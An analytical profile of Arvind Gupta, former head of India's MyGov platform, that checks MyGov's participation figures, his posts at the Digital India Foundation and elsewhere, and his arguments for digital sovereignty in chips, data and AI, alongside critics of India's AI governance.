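GovInsider's figure of 388 million comments is about 100 times too high. A June presentation by MyGov (2018) gives 38.76 lakh comments in 773 discussions. A lakh is 100,000, so this is 3.9 million comments, or about 5,000 per discussion. The digits in the two figures are almost the same, so someone probably misplaced the decimal point when converting from lakh. DNA's *Hello government, let's chat*, a favourable newspaper column from when MyGov also had 6.3 million users, reports just over 10,000 posts a week, whereas reaching 388 million in four years would have required almost 1.9 million a week.

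The Conversation's *Narendra Modi, India's social media star, struggles to get government online* makes the same kind of mistake, giving 35 million comments when MyGov had about 4 million users. The Hindu's 2016 figure was 34 lakh, or 3.4 million, so the error seems to come from reading "lakh" as "million".

Registration counts are easier to confirm but less informative. Business Standard reported 7.9 million users when Gupta left in July 2019, up from 6.2 million in June 2018. It repeated the July figure in October, when it may have been out of date. Udayavani's *MyGov users cross 1cr-mark, PMO hails website as vibrant centre for ideas* (2019) reported 10 million in December.

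Many of these people registered but commented little. Between mid-2016 and June 2018 the number of users rose by about three quarters, but total comments rose by only 14%. This pattern has continued, and by July 2026 MyGov had 63 million registered users but only 777,000 participants in its discussions over the previous five years.

### Participation or publicity?

The Asian Age, citing unnamed sources, reported that Gupta would have a second job guiding the social media accounts of ministries and their ministers, as well as the staff who ran the most important accounts. The sources said the prime minister's office had approved. He had already discussed strategy with Smriti Irani, then the information and broadcasting minister. The newspaper connected the appointment to the coming election and to his work on Modi's 2014 campaign.

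No named official confirms this in the article, but it fits what MyGov was doing. Gupta's MIT Solve profile, from his time as chief executive, says the platform was meant both to involve citizens in government and to "digitally communicate plans and policies to all Indians". The June 2018 presentation includes a quiz to acquaint people with the "Transformation led by the Government in the last 48 months", which was Modi's whole time as prime minister until then. It also reports 157 million missed calls to 1922, a number people ring to hear Modi's programme *Mann Ki Baat*, compared with about a million suggestions for the programme.

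MyGov's publicity work was well established before Gupta arrived. Factly found in *How much does the Government spend on Social Media advertising?* that MyGov spent Rs 106.61 crore (about $16 million) in the 2016-17 financial year, close to 90% of it on advertising and conferences. Scroll.in reported that in September 2017 the prime minister's office told ministries to promote their schemes more actively, under rules that let them pay social media influencers.

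There is a good case for such work, because people can neither claim benefits from a scheme they have never heard of nor comment on it. But it is harder to keep government information separate from campaigning when a former head of the ruling party's digital campaign takes charge a year before an election. It would be fair to judge the work by what the accounts published, because a post about who can apply for a loan serves the public in a way that a post praising Modi does not.

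The fullest independent study of MyGov is a doctoral thesis from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. Mathew (2020), in *Transition from E-Participation to Engagement on Government-Initiated Digital Platforms*, interviewed 75 registered users and five officials. Some users liked the platform and felt it gave ordinary people a place in government. Others thought its purpose was political and its information biased. Those who had commented on draft policies said the government rarely replied, that they could not really debate one another, and that they saw little effect on decisions. The officials agreed that the system was not built for two-way discussion.

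Mathew also asked about the government's decision in August 2019 to end the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir. Only 19 of the 75 users were willing to talk about it, and they could recall no discussion of it on MyGov, before or after. Gupta had left a month before the decision, so he was not responsible, but the case shows that a voluntary practice gives little protection when a decision is contentious.

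Interviews with 75 people cannot show how common these views are among millions of users. The thesis does not assess Gupta's term separately, and its criticisms mostly concern the platform's design, which he inherited. *Abstruse Characteristics of People Participation* (Manazir, 2024), a journal article on the Smart Cities campaign, also examines what stops people from taking part in decisions on MyGov.

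More favourable assessments come from sources closer to the government. *Platform for Citizen Engagement for Good Governance in India* (Singh and Kaushik, 2022) is a case study co-written by Gupta's successor. PIB's 2026 release says outside assessments from 2017 and 2025 found that MyGov had "significantly expanded the scope of public participation". Neither assessment dates from Gupta's term, and wider participation does not necessarily give participants more influence.

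None of this research measures whether MyGov improved the government's image. The BJP won again in May 2019, with more seats than in 2014, but a national result cannot show how much the ministries' social media accounts contributed.

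## The Digital India Foundation, present roles and views on digital sovereignty

Since leaving MyGov in July 2019, Gupta has worked mainly through his think tank, the Digital India Foundation. He told the Stimson Center that the foundation works on technology policy and digital sovereignty. It also does what he calls "digital diplomacy", presenting India's digital systems to other countries as a success story. Gupta also helps oversee a pension system, screens venture funds for the government and sits on a company board.

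### The foundation

The Digital India Foundation is not part of the government, despite its official-sounding name. Digital India is the government programme that Modi launched on 1 July 2015, according to Digital India's website. The Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company that the electronics and IT ministry set up, guides the programme. It was called Media Lab Asia until September 2017. Gupta used to sit on the corporation's board, according to the NPS Trust's profile of him. The India Foundation is a different think tank. Tofler's *Alliance of Digital India Foundation*, a company-data page, covers another body, which dates from September 2020 and whose named directors are other people.

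The Digital India Foundation already existed when Gupta ran MyGov. His World Economic Forum profile from those years calls him its head and co-founder. He may therefore have led a policy think tank and a government platform at the same time, although he told the Stimson Center that the foundation's policy work came after his full-time government role. His profiles give no founding date and name no other founder. Deccan Herald's *Joint effort from big tech, govt crucial to fight illegal online gambling* calls him "Founder" rather than co-founder.

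It is also unclear who funds the foundation. *Meta, Google must help combat India's illegal gambling, betting mkt*, a 2025 Business Standard report by Shinde, describes it as not-for-profit. An Indian non-profit can be a trust, a society or a company, and only companies file yearly accounts in a national register that anyone can search. Neither Gupta's profiles nor the press coverage specifies the foundation's legal form or its funders.

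The foundation's subjects have changed over time. The World Economic Forum's profile includes smart cities, electronics manufacturing and Indian software products, while Ashoka University's page includes the ethics of AI and supply-chain security. Webindia123's *As Digital India turns 11, govt bets on AI, semiconductors to drive* (2026) reports a similar move towards AI and chips in the Digital India programme. The foundation may be following the government's priorities, or both may be responding to changes in technology.

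In March 2025 the foundation published a report on illegal gambling. It valued the illegal market at more than $100 billion a year and counted 1.6 billion visits to four betting sites in the last three months of 2024. It recommended making companies such as Google and Meta liable for helping these sites find customers. Gupta told Business Standard that blocking websites was not enough, and that the government should also act against the advertising, payment and software firms that serve them.

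The traffic figures only modestly support this. Social media sent the four sites 42.8 million visits, less than 3% of the total. Links from other websites, mainly adult, sports, streaming and file-sharing sites, brought 247.5 million, or about 15%. Advertising may matter more than these figures imply, because a gambler who first finds a site through an advert can later type in its address. The $100 billion is harder to assess. DW, the German broadcaster, attributes a similar figure to another group, Think Change Forum, and describes it as money flowing into illegal sports betting. If the foundation's estimate measures the same thing, it greatly overstates what the operators earn, since much of the money goes back to gamblers as winnings.

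### Present and past posts

Gupta became a trustee of the NPS Trust, his newest public post, on 1 January 2026. The trust holds the National Pension System's investments on behalf of its savers. It also monitors the pension funds that manage the money, and its board meets every three months, according to *NPS Trust*, a page from the pension regulator, PFRDA. IANS's *PFRDA unveils policy reforms to promote sustainable growth of NPS* (2026) reports that the regulator appointed two other trustees that day, including the new chairperson, Dinesh Kumar Khara, a former chair of the State Bank of India. The finance ministry's announcement, reprinted in TaxGuru's *PFRDA introduces policy reforms to promote sustainable growth of NPS* (2026), at one point mistakenly places all three on the "Board of PFRDA" instead of the trust's board.

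The same announcement lists him as a member of the investment committee for the government's Fund of Funds for Startups. The scheme puts government money into private venture funds, which then invest in young companies. According to Startup India's *SIDBI in the States Conference*, the committee does the first screening of the venture funds and consists of outside experts and officials from SIDBI, the state development bank that manages the money. The original Rs 10,000 crore (100 billion rupees) has all gone to 145 venture funds, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Startup India Fund of Funds 2.0 to mobilize venture capital*. The government approved a second fund in 2026. Tech Observer reports that a committee of experts will also assess its applicants but does not name the members, so Gupta's role in the second fund is uncertain.

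He also advises the Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC), a government-backed attempt to open up online shopping as UPI opened up payments. Its technical rules do not depend on any specific platform, so a shop and its customer can use different apps. ONDC lists Gupta as a member of the advisory council that the government set up for the network in 2021.

Gupta was also an independent director of ONDC until May 2025. Storyboard18's *Arvind Gupta steps down as independent director at ONDC* (2025) links his exit to those of the chief executive, the chairperson and the chief business officer, and reports that the departures had raised doubts about the network's leadership. Inc42's *Top-Level Exits Continue At ONDC As Independent Director Arvind Gupta Quits* reports that three independent directors remained after he left. Outlook Business' *ONDC Independent Director Arvind Gupta Resigns After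 Completing Three-Year Term* carries ONDC's statement that he had served a full term and decided not to continue. This makes his exit more routine than the headlines suggest, but does not explain why he chose to leave.

He is a non-executive director of the credit-rating agency Acuité, according to its *Board of Directors* page, and an adviser to the venture-capital firm Kalaari Capital. He is also an adjunct professor at his old institute in Varanasi and visiting faculty in entrepreneurship at Ashoka University. BRICS Business Magazine calls him an expert of the Valdai Discussion Club, a Russian foreign-policy forum. The NPS Trust's profile lists him as a foreign member of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The academy normally gives that honour for scientific research, so the claim needs confirmation from the academy.

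Several profiles are out of date. Ashoka University still lists him on the ONDC board, and Informa Connect's page for a June 2026 conference mentions his "recent" appointment to a council "to curb digital monopolies", which is probably the ONDC council of 2021. His past directorships include the engineering company Larsen & Toubro and the State Trading Corporation (STC). Ashoka's page lists ITC, a tobacco and consumer-goods company, instead of STC, perhaps because someone misread the abbreviation.

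Holding so many posts can create conflicts of interest even if everyone behaves properly. If Kalaari applied for money from the start-up fund, for example, Gupta's duty to assess it strictly for the government would conflict with his role as its adviser, and he would have to stay out of the decision. His pension and credit-rating posts overlap less directly. He helps oversee pension funds, which use credit ratings when they buy bonds, and he sits on the board of a company that sells ratings. There is no sign that either overlap has caused a problem. Governments appoint people like Gupta for their knowledge of the industry, and such people usually have ties to it. In his public commentary, the simplest remedy is to disclose those ties, so that readers of his views on open networks know he helped to found one.

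### The case for digital sovereignty

Gupta argues for digital sovereignty as a safeguard in a crisis. If a conflict in the Middle East cut the data links between India and the United States, he told the Stimson Center, "my financial sector should keep working nonetheless." That means keeping the data, data centres, software and the people who run them within India's reach. Financial firms must already store their data in India, he said, though they may keep copies abroad for analysis.

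He applies the same reasoning to hardware, arguing that India should make the chips that now go into every car, fridge and television, or at least certify that they contain no malware or back doors. He says telecoms networks need similar care. He does not expect India to build everything itself, and is happy for foreign companies to develop software there, provided that "final control" lies with the business using it or with the government. He did not say which should prevail if the two disagree.

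Gupta's argument covers aims that call for different policies. Keeping banks open in a crisis takes spare capacity inside India. He also wants fraud investigators to be able to use financial records without another country's permission, which a complete copy of the records in Mumbai would allow. He considers India's control over online content part of sovereignty too, but that control does nothing to keep a bank running, so someone could accept his argument about banks without accepting the one about speech.

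He cites Russia as a warning, saying it depended too much on American technology before the war in Ukraine and "paid the price for that". Russia's experience also shows that a country can benefit from controlling only part of the technology it uses. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in March 2022, cards that Russian banks had already issued kept working inside the country because a national system processed the payments. Russia had built that system after earlier sanctions, without first having to make its own chips.

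Gupta scored India at 40 to 50 out of 100 for technology sovereignty and the United States at about 60, and thought no country could hope for more than 90. He offered no method, so these scores are impressions. He marked the United States down because Taiwan makes its hardware, with machines from the Netherlands, and because much of its talent is in India. But he seems to treat every foreign link as a loss of control, even where the other country depends just as heavily on the United States. He did not score China, but it might well rank above India on such a scale because it has its own platforms and telecoms suppliers, and Gupta does not want India to copy it.

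### Chips, AI models and Chinese apps

Gupta would start with everyday chips, such as those in cars, phones and security cameras, because India can replace these sooner than high-end AI chips like Nvidia's H100. This order makes sense if the aims are jobs, a smaller import bill and cameras that people can trust. By June 2026 the government had approved 12 semiconductor projects worth 1.64 trillion rupees, according to Webindia123.

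It does much less for AI. Webindia123 also reports that India's national AI effort has more than 45,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Foreign companies design these chips, so if supply were cut off, India could keep using the ones it has but would struggle to replace or add to them.

Making phones in India may do little to reduce the country's dependence on foreign software. Gupta said that 97% or 98% of India's phone users are on Android and that India makes 95% of those phones. But Google, an American company, develops Android, so India could keep its payment servers within the country and still depend on Google for the software most customers use to pay.

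AI models create a similar dependence. The government's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser warns that a company's choices in training a model can affect many services built on it, and that relying solely on foreign models has implications for sovereignty. A PIB paper from February 2026 presents home-grown models as a way to reduce that reliance. By the paper's count, Bhashini, the translation platform that Gupta praises, has more than 350 models, but these do specific jobs such as recognising speech and could not replace the most capable general models. Digital India's *Sovereign AI Key to India’s Transition from Consumer to Global AI Creator* (2026) describes a session at India's AI summit that month on how the country could go from consuming AI to creating it.

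A cut-off in AI is no longer only hypothetical. *India's AI Reckoning* (Jain and Tiwari, 2026) lists American restrictions on advanced AI models among the shocks behind India's new interest in regulation. In May 2026, Gateway House warned of a different danger, that a foreign company whose AI can find weaknesses in the world's software holds a "master key" to India's banks and infrastructure. Storing data in India does not protect against this, because the weaknesses are in software that Indian systems also use.

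Gupta called AI "the new battleground" and said that India should aim for "good control" of its digital systems rather than absolute control. Applied to AI, this could mean that a bank may use a foreign model as long as it can quickly switch to another, though Gupta did not go into that detail. The standard would be hard to meet if only a few foreign companies made models good enough for the job.

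Gupta overstated how far India has gone in shutting out Chinese technology. He said in an interview that in June 2020 "we banned all Chinese platforms in India. Not one, but all." The government's first order, on 29 June, banned 59 apps, including TikTok and WeChat, and further orders banned 118 more that September and 43 in November. Later in the interview he said, more accurately, that India had "removed certain players". He also said that India's 5G network contains no Chinese technology and is probably the only one of its kind, but the big American operators also built theirs without Huawei.

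### Three models of data

Gupta classifies approaches to data by their purpose. He calls the American model "data for capitalization", in which large technology companies turn data into profit. China's is "data for surveillance", with capitalism added, and India's is "data for development". He jokingly adds a European model, "data for regulation". He says the American and Chinese models are top-down, while India builds from the bottom up. His main example is the 550 million bank accounts India has opened for people who may have no money to deposit. He would also rather have 500 big start-ups using shared public systems than five or ten technology giants.

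These labels describe intentions better than practice. UPI began as a top-down project, and the 500 start-ups would presumably want to make money from data too. Gupta's leading example, the use of wider data in credit checks, also helps lenders profit. The real difference he points to is competition, since many firms can build on a system that none of them owns.

The contrast with China depends on what the Indian state can do with personal data. Gupta's main safeguard, DEPA, deals with sharing that a customer has agreed to, but surveillance usually happens without consent. Indian law is more permissive there. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets the central government exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order. Storing data in India also makes it easier for those agencies to reach. Gupta would probably answer, as he told the Stimson Center, that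 India, unlike China, has "democratic norms". That difference is real, but its value to a citizen depends on whether courts and parliament can find out how agencies use their exemptions and stop abuses.

### The critics and AI governance

"Techno-legal", Gupta's word for DEPA, also describes India's approach to AI. In the India Today article *Aligning AI with the Public Interest*, Aneja (2026) argues that this approach falls well short and that economic competition and corporate influence have weakened governments' will to regulate. The loan example shows what such an approach can miss. Software can ensure that a lender sees only the records an applicant agreed to share, but it cannot determine whether the lender's algorithm treated the applicant fairly. An applicant who needs the money may also agree to share almost anything.

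Gupta would probably not argue that technology is enough by itself. He writes on Kalaari's website that "getting the policy architecture right is as important as any single innovation" and that institutions need to keep pace with technology. He and Aneja could agree on this and still disagree about whether India's present rules are strong enough.

Other critics question the evidence for digital public infrastructure, the basis of Gupta's development model. Princeton University's research project *Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) and Artificial Intelligence (AI) in India* states that many of the claimed benefits "have not been rigorously examined or tested". He would probably point to the scale of use, from the 550 million accounts to UPI's billions of payments. Those numbers show that people use the systems, but to show that the systems made people better off, researchers would need to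 compare similar households or shops with and without them.

IT for Change's *digital public infrastructure*, a page from an Indian campaign and research group, calls for such systems to stay "truly public", with equity and ethical governance at their centre. Gupta would answer that they are open to any company, but a system open to every company can still give the people whose data it carries little say in how it works. AI makes this more pressing because companies and ministries now want to use data from public systems in new ways. Gateway House's *DPI for AI and AI for DPI* (2026) argues that they should do so without weakening the legal safeguards on how that data is collected and used.

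On 11 June 2026, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, indicated that India's government might change its approach to governing AI, according to Nadkarni (2026) in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Six days earlier, the Stimson Center had published its interview with Gupta, in which he discussed rules for AI mostly in connection with elections, where he stresses disclosure. Disclosure helps less when an algorithm has refused someone a loan, because that person also needs to know the reason and to have someone who can reverse the decision.
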